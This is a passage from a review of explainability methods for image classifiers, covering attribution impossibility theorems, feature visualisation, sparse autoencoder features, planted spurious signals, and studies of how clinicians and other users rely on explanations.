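None of these methods measures how much of a decision is left unexplained. Deep k-nearest neighbours counts labels, ORCA ranks phrases, and the heat maps compare regions. FailSAE uses features whether or not anyone can name them, and it leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

CANARY comes closest, because it scores the residual left after removing the 512 directions of greatest variation from a representation. But some of those directions may not correspond to anything a person can recognise, and a recognisable concept may remain in the residual. CANARY also measures how unusual the residual is, whereas the unexplained remainder is the amount that unnamed evidence adds to the margin. An unusual residual adds nothing to the margin if it lies in directions that the head ignores. An ordinary residual can still supply most of the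 margin, as it would for patient C if every pneumonia X-ray in the hospital carried the same tag.

A direct experiment would start with a fixed classifier and set of concepts whose names someone has checked by editing pictures. For each of several thousand new X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, the investigator would compute the margin, subtract the concepts' contributions and record the remainder. She would then test whether the classifier mislabels X-rays with large remainders more often than those with small ones.

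An investigator would have to avoid using the remainder's share of the margin, because that share is large whenever the margin is small. Suppose two X-rays each have a remainder of 0.5, one with a margin of 2.5 and the other with a margin of 0.6. The unexplained shares are 20% and 83%. The second label is more likely to be wrong, but its confidence of 65% already indicates that. A finding that mostly unexplained labels are often wrong might therefore only reflect the fact that uncertain labels are often wrong.

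The investigator can address this by comparing X-rays with about the same margin, as with patients A to D. Suppose she collects 1,000 with margins close to 2.5. If the classifier's 92% confidence is accurate, about 80 of the labels are wrong. She divides the X-rays into the 500 with the smallest remainders and the 500 with the largest. If each half contains about 40 errors, the remainder doesn't help predict errors beyond what confidence already does. If the small-remainder half contains 20 errors and the large-remainder half contains 60, the error rates are 4% and 12%, and a doctor has good reason to check the X-rays with large remainders more carefully. The investigator could then combine the remainder with confidence, using separate X-rays to choose the weight, and report how much the AUROC and FPR95 improve.

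A positive result would still need a control that repeats the analysis with the same number of unnamed directions, chosen to rebuild the representation equally well. If the part of the representation those directions miss predicts errors just as accurately, the readable concepts are irrelevant. The warning would come from the X-ray being unusual, and a method like CANARY would provide it without any concepts.

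The experiment also needs X-rays from a second hospital, where the tag does not predict pneumonia. As long as the tag does predict pneumonia, a classifier that relies on it gives the right label, so a large remainder caused by the tag would not be associated with more errors.

The existing results suggest that the effect would be modest for a good classifier on familiar pictures. Confidence already captures most of what distance reveals there, and a large remainder would be a weaker warning of dangerous cases because it can also come from ordinary evidence that the network stores in an awkward form. A larger effect is more plausible at the second hospital, since CANARY gained most on naturally unusual pictures. In a discouraging side result, however, Shin and Kim found that the residual from a sparse autoencoder, the method that people hope will yield readable features, predicted errors about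 2 points less well than the residual from unnamed directions.

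## Can a clear explanation still be wrong about the classifier?

A large unexplained remainder is at best a modest warning that a label is wrong. People also make the opposite inference and trust a label because its explanation is clear. This can fail even when the explanation is true of the classifier, as it was for Patient B, whose diagnosis was wrong. A clear explanation can also be false about the classifier. Researchers have studied this problem in synthetic images of what a unit responds to, scores that divide a prediction among the parts of a picture, and the features of sparse autoencoders.

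### Synthetic images of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the image step by step so that a chosen unit in the network responds more strongly. People then take the finished image to show what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs. They also report a more important result about networks that nobody has tampered with.

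If a synthetic image of a cat explains how a network recognises real cats, it should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat does on the way to the output. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in Inception-V1, an older image classifier. They visualised units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one known class, so they knew what each image should show. At each layer, they compared the activations for two images using a rank correlation, which is high when the same units are the most active for both. They rescaled the results so that, on average, two photographs score 1 if they show the same class and 0 if they show different classes.

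Suppose that at some layer the average correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and the synthetic cat. The visualisation then scores (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. In this layer's representation, the synthetic cat is only slightly more similar to a cat photograph than an aeroplane is.

The real scores were close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, the activations for a class's photographs were no more similar to those for its visualisation than to those for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

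A useful visualisation could differ from a photograph in its edges and textures, which the earliest layers respond to. The low scores matter more in the middle layers, because earlier researchers had described some of these as responding to parts of objects. The rise near the end is only weakly reassuring. The procedure optimises the image to activate the class's unit, so the layers just before that unit must carry some pattern that favours the class, however it arose.

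Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They tested one standard method on one network, and a low score does not prove that every detail in the image is misleading. A synthetic cat with strange colours could activate unusual units early in the network and still correctly suggest that the unit for that class responds to pointed ears. But someone would have to confirm that with real photographs.

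### What a maximum reveals about other pictures

A better visualisation method might pass this check, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect one could achieve. They assume the user knows which picture makes a unit respond most strongly, which makes it respond most weakly, and how strong each response is. The user then has to predict the unit's response to another picture.

Suppose a unit has two input pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and computes a × (first pixel) + (1 − a) × (second pixel), where a is between 0 and 1. The response is highest when both pixels are bright, so a perfect visualisation of what the unit responds to most is the same all-bright picture whatever a is. But if only the first pixel is bright, the response equals a, which could be 0.9 in one network and 0.1 in another. The user can't tell from the visualisation which network they have.

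A user who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest response will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. There is always another function of the same kind, with the same maximum and minimum, for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some picture.

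| What the user already knows about the unit | Can they predict its response approximately? | Can they predict whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It belongs to a trained neural network | no | no |
| Its response never falls as any input rises | no | no |
| Its response cannot change faster than a known rate | no | only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | no | no |
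| It is a multiple of a single input plus a constant | yes | yes |

An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so the last row of the table doesn't help with it. However, "no" in the table means that there is no guarantee across all functions of that kind and all possible inputs, including pictures of pure noise. A particular network could be much more predictable on ordinary photographs. But visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any natural picture does, so the user has to infer how the unit responds to ordinary photographs from an image unlike any of them.

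### Contributions that add up and still mislead

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction instead of a unit. Two of the best known, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the picture with a baseline, such as an all-black image or a sample of training pictures, and divide the difference in the classifier's score among the pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up the score's sensitivity to each pixel along a straight path from the baseline to the picture.

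Both methods are complete, so the contributions add up to the whole difference in score. Both are also linear, so if a model's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with both properties can be useless for predicting how a small change in a feature would affect the score, even though these properties are often cited as reasons to trust the methods.

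Suppose a classifier has a single input feature x, and its score is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the two scores, so the attribution to x must be 1. Many different functions pass through those two points, and they all get this same attribution.

| Score as a function of x | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 | Score at x = 1.1 |
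|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2x − x² | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |

A user who sees an attribution of +1 might conclude that increasing x would raise the score. That is true for only the first of the three functions.

An attribution of zero can also mislead a doctor into thinking that the classifier ignores a feature. Suppose a hospital tag with brightness b, from 0 to 1, adds 4b(1 − b) to the margin for pneumonia. A fully bright tag adds nothing, just like no tag, so its attribution is 0. But if another hospital prints the tag at half brightness, it adds 1.0 to the margin.

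Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to models with many features. The user wants to know whether a model shows some behaviour near the current picture, such as a score that falls as one pixel gets brighter, and applies some rule to the attributions to decide. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all models that show the behaviour, that the rule detects it. Its specificity is the lowest probability, across all models that show a chosen alternative behaviour, that the rule raises no alarm. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

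specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that ignores the model and raises an alarm at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. No rule based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem mainly assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user asks about, and that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this. The proof keeps the model unchanged near the picture and changes it further away to give the attribution any chosen value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the picture and have identical attributions, so any rule that uses only the attributions must treat them alike.

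The gradient, which is the slope at the current input, avoids this problem for very small changes, and in the table it correctly distinguishes the three functions. For large changes, it can be less accurate than the attribution. The third function's slope of −1 suggests that reducing x from 1 to 0 would raise the score, but the score falls by 1, as the attribution of 1 correctly indicates.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, points out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of reference inputs. Reading the results as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which rarely hold.

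A theorem about all flexible models doesn't show whether the networks people train have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of three sets of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothing and the photographs of CIFAR-10. For individual pixels, they asked whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to it. They found the right answers by changing the pixel by up to 10% of its range and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On pictures, the same was true of the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. On tables of data, these three simpler methods sometimes did much better.

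This is good evidence against taking the value at a single pixel literally. It is weaker evidence against heat maps as doctors use them, because doctors look for regions, not the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter. A map could be nearly useless for questions about single pixels and still highlight a hospital tag.

### Putting a definite question to the classifier

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, the user might ask whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the score by more than 1%. They try random values within that range and raise an alarm if any of them changes the score by more than 1%. There are no false alarms, because the user has observed the change that triggers each one. The test can miss a change, but trying more values makes that less likely.

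If the score cannot change faster than some rate L, then n attempts detect the change with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in score that matters and δ is the range of the feature. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, a single attempt succeeds at least 40% of the time, and five attempts succeed at least 92% of the time.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A random attempt may have to get all ten pixels right at once, and if each has a 40% chance, the joint chance is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. By the same arithmetic, twenty pixels would take about 200 million runs, and a hospital tag may cover hundreds of pixels.

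An investigator can avoid most of this work by asking a narrower question. Painting out the whole tag takes one run and shows how the margin changes without the tag. It does not show how the margin would change if the tag were fainter or in another corner.

A counterfactual explanation presents a changed version of the input that would have received a different result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that, without some guarantee of stability, such an explanation does not narrow down which continuous function the model might be any further than the original prediction did. The model's score could cross the threshold at exactly the edited picture and cross back right beside it. If patient D's label changes from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" when the investigator covers the tag with a grey box, she should repeat the test with other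 shades and on other patients' X-rays before concluding that the classifier generally relies on the tag.

### Correlated features and retrained networks

Suppose a hospital's portable scanner leaves a bright line along the edge of every X-ray that has the hospital's tag. A network could predict the training labels equally well from the tag or the line, and chance during training may determine which it uses more. If the hospital retrains the network, it may use the other one more, even though its accuracy stays the same.

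Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive a limit on explanations from this. They prove that no ranking of such features by importance can have all of these properties:

- It is faithful, so that it agrees with the order of importance in each model.
- It is stable, so that it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete, so that it ranks one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with contributions adding up to a score.

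The proof starts with two trained models, one that relies more on the tag and one that relies more on the line. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say the tag. If the ranking is stable, it also puts the tag first for the model that relies more on the line, so it is not faithful to that model.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that training can produce models that rank the same features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable with common training methods when correlated features are interchangeable. Correlation alone is not enough, since they found no instability in a loan dataset where one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important. But in a breast-cancer dataset, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models.

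Almost all their evidence comes from tables of numbers. The closest case to image classification is a set of 64-pixel images of the digits 0 and 1. Of the 2,016 pairs of pixels, 572 were unstable, but the models were collections of decision trees, not neural networks. The work is also a preprint, and it misstates the earlier theorem. It says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity are incompatible, but SHAP has both properties. The short proof does not depend on that mistake.

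Caraker and colleagues suggest training many models, often 25 or more, and averaging the attributions. Suppose half of the models give the tag 2.0 and the line 0, and the other half do the reverse. The average is 1.0 for each, so they tie in the ranking. The average is stable, but it describes none of the models. A researcher who wants to know which signals are in the data may find it useful. A doctor whose classifier gives the tag 2.0 needs an explanation of that classifier, and the theorem allows a faithful one. She would need a new explanation if the hospital retrained the classifier, even if its accuracy did not change.

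### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Sparse autoencoders create a different risk of misreading. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Its attention layers mix information between patches, so the numbers for one patch can depend on the whole picture. Investigators usually name an autoencoder's features by looking at the patches where they are most active, so a name can describe what those patches show when the feature is responding to something elsewhere in the picture.

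Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the image patches where a feature is most active may not be what activates it. In the image network of a version of CLIP, a feature they call "despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background. When they traced the activation back to the picture, it came from spilled pills elsewhere, and the feature became active only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face.

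In a medical image, the mistake could look much more convincing. Suppose a feature's activation at a lung patch equals 0.1 × the cloudiness of the lung + 0.9 × the presence of the hospital tag. A tagged X-ray with a perfectly clear lung gives an activation of 0.9, and a map of the activation highlights the lung, so an investigator might name the feature "cloudy lung".

Han and colleagues find the responsible patches with an attribution method designed for transformers. They check the result with an insertion test because attribution methods can mislead. They add patches from the original to a blank picture, in order of supposed importance, and measure how quickly the feature's activation returns. In the invented example, adding the lung patch first restores an activation of at most 0.1, while adding the tag first restores 0.9. In the real tests, patches chosen by tracing restored the activation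 faster than patches chosen by where the feature was active, with a small improvement even for features that were active in the right place.

For most features, the usual naming method still pointed to roughly the right place. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand for mismatches between the active patches and the traced ones. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14% of the features. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

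The insertion test is stronger evidence than the traced map because it runs the network on changed pictures. But a mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to it in unusual ways. The test also shows only what activates a feature. Measuring the feature's effect on the label requires changing something inside the network, as Sharma did with the aircraft classifier.

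### Which claims survive

Defenders of these methods can reply that a theorem about flexible models in general may not describe the particular model they use, and that users may ask easier questions than those in the theorems. Bilodeau and colleagues partly agree. Their theorem leaves open the possibility that training gives real networks extra structure that makes attributions more informative, and all the methods they studied work for linear models. Their tests on images did not find such a benefit but covered only small images and questions about single pixels.

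The exception for linear models is useful for explanations in terms of concepts. In the earlier X-ray example, the margin computed from the concepts was 2.0 × cloudiness + 1.2 × blur. Dividing the contribution of cloudiness by its value always gives 2.0, which is exactly how much this margin rises for each unit of cloudiness, so the impossibility theorem is not an obstacle here. Such an explanation can therefore support a claim that a pixel heat map cannot. It still does not show which pixels determine the cloudiness value, and it leaves out the unexplained remainder.

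Feature visualisations are also still useful. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration but not for confirmation, and advise combining them with real pictures that activate the unit. If a visualisation of a "wolf" unit is full of white ground, an investigator has a reason to test wolves on grass and huskies in snow. The visualisation narrows her search, but the evidence comes from the tests. She would need the tests even after looking at the real pictures that activate the unit most, because Geirhos and colleagues note that someone can manipulate a network to make those pictures misleading too.

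Causal tests are better at showing that a classifier uses something than at showing that it uses nothing else. An investigator can paint out the tag and see whether patient C's prediction changes. A heat map that highlights only the lung does not establish that the tag has no effect. A successful test of the lung does not establish this either, because the classifier might respond to both. To rule out other influences, she would have to test each one she could think of, and she might still miss some.

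Suppose edits to patient A's X-ray confirm that the cloudy patch raises the margin by 1.6. The doctor can then safely say that the classifier responds to the patch, but not yet that it would ignore a tag on the next patient's X-ray. The second claim is harder to establish, and anyone who treats a clear explanation as proof of a reliable decision needs it.

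## Can people use explanations to find unreliable classifiers?

Theorems about what an explanation can guarantee do not settle whether explanations are useful in practice. An engineer looking through a few hundred heat maps might notice that some highlight a hospital tag, and that could be enough to prevent a bad classifier from being used on patients. To test whether people notice such faults, researchers need classifiers whose faults they already know.

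### Classifiers with a planted fault

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately made unreliable classifiers. They consider an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but she doesn't know this and has only explanation methods to help her find out.

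The researchers used three tasks: estimating a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. In each task, they planted a signal in the training pictures of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the "pre-puberty" class. People can easily see the tag and the stripes, but the blur is hard to notice.

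Adebayo and colleagues used a spurious score to confirm that a network had learned to rely on the signal. They took images without the signal that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the fraction that switched to the class linked to the signal. If adding the tag switches 90 of 100 hand X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

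### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

With both sorts of network available, they could measure three things about an explanation method:

- The known-signal measure uses a spurious network and pictures that contain the signal. It compares the explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, so a high score is good.
- The unknown-signal measure uses pictures without the signal. It compares the spurious network's explanations with a normal network's. A high score is bad, because nothing about the spurious network looks unusual.
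- The false-alarm measure uses pictures with the signal and again compares the two networks. A high score is bad here too, because the normal network appears to rely on the signal when it does not.

For heat maps, the score is a standard index of how similar two images look. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values while working back through the network. These are the results for hand X-rays.

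| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

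When the tag is in the picture, all four methods highlight it fairly well, but none of them highlights the blur. Guided backpropagation looks best on the tag, but it also highlights the tag most strongly in networks that ignore it. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type barely depend on the network's later layers. That would explain both results, because a method that mostly traces edges will highlight a sharp-edged tag whether or not the network uses it.

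The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal a tag the user doesn't know about. But three of the methods score below 0.4, which is only weak similarity by the paper's own rule, so the spurious network's maps did look different from the normal network's. An engineer who has only the spurious network, whose maps show a hand, couldn't use that difference. She would need a normal network for comparison, and she would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ from each other.

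The concept method, TCAV, uses pictures that the user collects to show a concept. It finds the direction in the internal representation that separates them from other pictures, then measures how sensitive a class's logit is to movement in that direction. When Adebayo and colleagues supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the network's reliance on it, but it failed on the blur even when they tested for it explicitly. When they compared scores for only the clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

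People still needed to know the signal in advance when concepts were found automatically. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats each as a candidate concept. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not help with the stripes or the blur.

The last method ranks training pictures by their influence on the network's result for a new picture. If the new picture has a tag and the network relies on tags, the top-ranked training pictures tend to have tags too. A user who suspects the tag will notice this. The ranking can falsely reassure other users, because it is commonly judged by the share of top-ranked pictures that come from the correct class, and that share was higher for the spurious networks.

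All three kinds of method can therefore confirm a suspicion about a visible signal if the user chooses the right pictures and asks about the right class. They don't help much if the user has no suspicion yet.

### Two hundred people rate the networks

Similarity scores are only a stand-in for what people do, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. They rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or, in the control condition, only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

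| What participants saw | Not warned: normal network | Not warned: spurious network | Warned: normal network | Warned: spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Explanations made participants without a warning more doubtful of the spurious network. They rated it 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they saw any of the explanations, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject the spurious network. The influential pictures also lowered the normal network's rating, so the participants who saw them were not responding to the fault.

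"Ineffective" seems slightly too strong for SmoothGrad and TCAV, where the spurious network's median rating was one point below the normal network's. A cautious company might investigate after a drop like that, but only if it knew that the normal rating was 4, and an engineer with a single network would not know that.

Among the warned participants, only those who used TCAV rated the spurious network below the midpoint. One likely reason is that TCAV reports a separate score for each concept, so someone warned about a suspicious signal knows which score to check. Warned participants who used SmoothGrad rated the network 3, which did not differ significantly from the control group's 4.

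The ratings are noisy. Warned participants who saw only predictions preferred the spurious network to the normal one, and much of that preference may be due to chance. Dog breeds are also easier to judge than X-rays, so a radiologist might do worse, though they might do better by noticing medically absurd evidence.

Some later studies do not test whether people can discover a fault unprompted. In the user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions explain the example of wolves and snow and ask participants to mark concepts that look spurious. Participants therefore already know what sort of fault to look for, much as in the warned condition.

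### Information in explanations that people miss

People might miss a fault because the explanations contain no trace of it, or because people cannot see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the person with a program.

They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes for each planted signal. The signals were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. They then trained a detector on explanations from 70 networks of each type, labeled by type, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the detector's accuracy on those 60 networks, so guessing gives 50%.

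The score draws on information theory. An ideal detector's average error, measured in bits, equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. The divergence is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Real detectors fell short of the ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

| Explanation | First set of shapes (square, stripe, noise) | Second set of shapes (square, stripe, noise) |
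|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients heat maps | 79.9%, 83.1%, 71.7% | 100%, 99.6%, 98.7% |
| Influential training pictures | 88.7%, 88.1%, 79.5% | 67.5%, 86.7%, 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5%, 70.7%, 74.4% | 59.5%, 72.0%, 56.9% |

Most surprisingly, on the second set of shapes, the detector identified spurious networks with at least 98% accuracy from heat maps of pictures that did not contain the signal or belong to the class it marked. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that a person could use to spot the fault. Learning to rely on the signal had apparently changed how the networks processed unrelated pictures.

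They also criticise the earlier measures. In a test with artificial explanations, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, and perfect heat maps scored 1.000. Their own score separated the two, at 51% for noise and 82% for perfect maps. The criticism may depend on how one prepares the maps, since Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images score close to zero on the same similarity index. Even so, a raw similarity score is hard to interpret without the noise comparison.

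This reply shows that explanations can contain evidence of a fault nobody has noticed, but the fault was "unknown" only in a limited sense. The detector had learned from labelled examples of networks with exactly the same signal, and a hospital that could assemble such examples would already know about the tag. The useful experiment would be to train the detector on squares and stripes and test it on a new kind of signal. Until that works, the result is mainly a reason to develop better tools, and it doesn't help an engineer who inspects heat maps by eye.

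### Three effects on a person judging one label

A doctor usually has a narrower task than the engineer, because she has to decide whether to accept one label for one patient. An explanation could increase her trust in the classifier or make that trust better placed, so that she accepts right labels more often than wrong ones. It could also improve her final decisions. Studies often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about another.

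Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 of 100 X-rays correctly on her own, and a classifier gets 80 right. If a persuasive heat map makes her trust the classifier enough to accept every label, her score rises to 80, but she is no better at telling which labels are wrong. Now suppose a better explanation leads her to reject exactly the 20 wrong labels and accept the rest. If those 20 X-rays are also the hardest and she misdiagnoses them all herself, her score is still 80, even though she now trusts the classifier only when it is right.

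*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which covers how researchers measure these effects, notes that a correct label can come with a wrong explanation, so a person who notices that the explanation is wrong may reject the correct label.

### Do explanations increase trust?

Explanations often increase the trust people report in a classifier. A 2024 systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, covered seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In interviews about chest X-ray software for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a radiologist said that the heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw", but that confidence is justified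 only if the map is faithful to how the software made its decision.

People are also willing to accept a less accurate classifier if it explains its decisions. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points, or almost 11 extra errors per hundred decisions, for high-risk uses such as driving. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many errors the explanations help people catch.

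### Do people accept the right labels?

Kim and colleagues measured this in 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited online. They compared four methods:

- Grad-CAM draws a heat map for an ordinary network.
- BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions, so that its heat map is part of the computation.
- ProtoPNet compares regions of the picture with "prototypes", which are patches from training pictures.
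- ProtoTree makes similar comparisons one after another, as in a decision tree.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanation. Most of the pictures came from a collection of 200 bird species that few people can tell apart.

| Method and pictures | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
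|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 80% of them right. A person who accepted labels at the Grad-CAM rates for birds would accept 579 of the 800 right labels and 134 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the labels she accepted, 81.2% would be right, only slightly more than the 80% she would get by accepting every label. At the ProtoPNet rates, 84.5% would be right.

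In a second task, participants saw four possible classes for one picture, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps for bird pictures chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. In those same wrong cases, they identified the class the network had predicted 53.6% of the time. The maps gave them some information about the network's choice but almost none about whether it was correct.

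Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even incorrect predictions. Their studies are better evidence that people trust incorrect predictions than that explanations cause this trust. No group of participants went without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People may accept most predictions with or without an explanation. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants were not bird experts.

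*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes how the prototype methods were treated. The interface sorted prototypes by class and hid their activation values, which does not match how many of these models make decisions, and participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine-grained scale. A better interface might raise the scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The criticism applies less to the heat-map results.

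Newer studies report more success with different tasks. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose between an explanation built from the classes that a picture activated most and one built from random classes. On ImageNet, they picked the better match significantly more often than chance. A random class is much easier to rule out than the second most likely species of bird, so this result shows that the explanations contain some information, but not that people can use it to catch plausible errors.

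*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about scanned documents and marks where it found the answer. Study participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones. They could often recover the correct answer from the explanation alone, and they said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong.

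The difference from the bird studies is probably that these users could check the answer themselves. If someone asks for the total on an invoice and the model marks the date, anyone who can read will see the mistake. A highlighted wing doesn't help a person who can't tell two warblers apart. Radiologists are in between, because they can check whether a marked patch looks like pneumonia but not a texture that only the network detects.

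### Do decisions improve?

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured all three effects on the same people. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound pictures of the head. They normally use measurements, so judging by eye was unfamiliar. They assessed 65 pictures in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a network's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third.

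The network was an adapted ProtoPNet that assigned each picture to one of 13 age ranges. Its explanations showed the clinician regions of the new picture paired with regions the network rated as similar in earlier pictures of fetuses whose age was known.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
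| Reliance that was appropriate | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Reliance counts as appropriate if a clinician moves towards the network's estimate when it is closer to the truth than her first estimate, and does not move towards it when it is further away. Suppose her first estimate is 20 weeks, the network's is 24 and the true age is 23. Moving to 22 is appropriate reliance, while staying at 20 is under-reliance.

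The estimate alone reduced the error by a third. Adding the explanation produced no significant change in error, trust or appropriate reliance, although the clinicians became slightly more confident. Ten people are too few to rule out a useful benefit. The individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues publish average out to an improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% range from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Practice could also account for part of any improvement, because everyone saw the explanations last.

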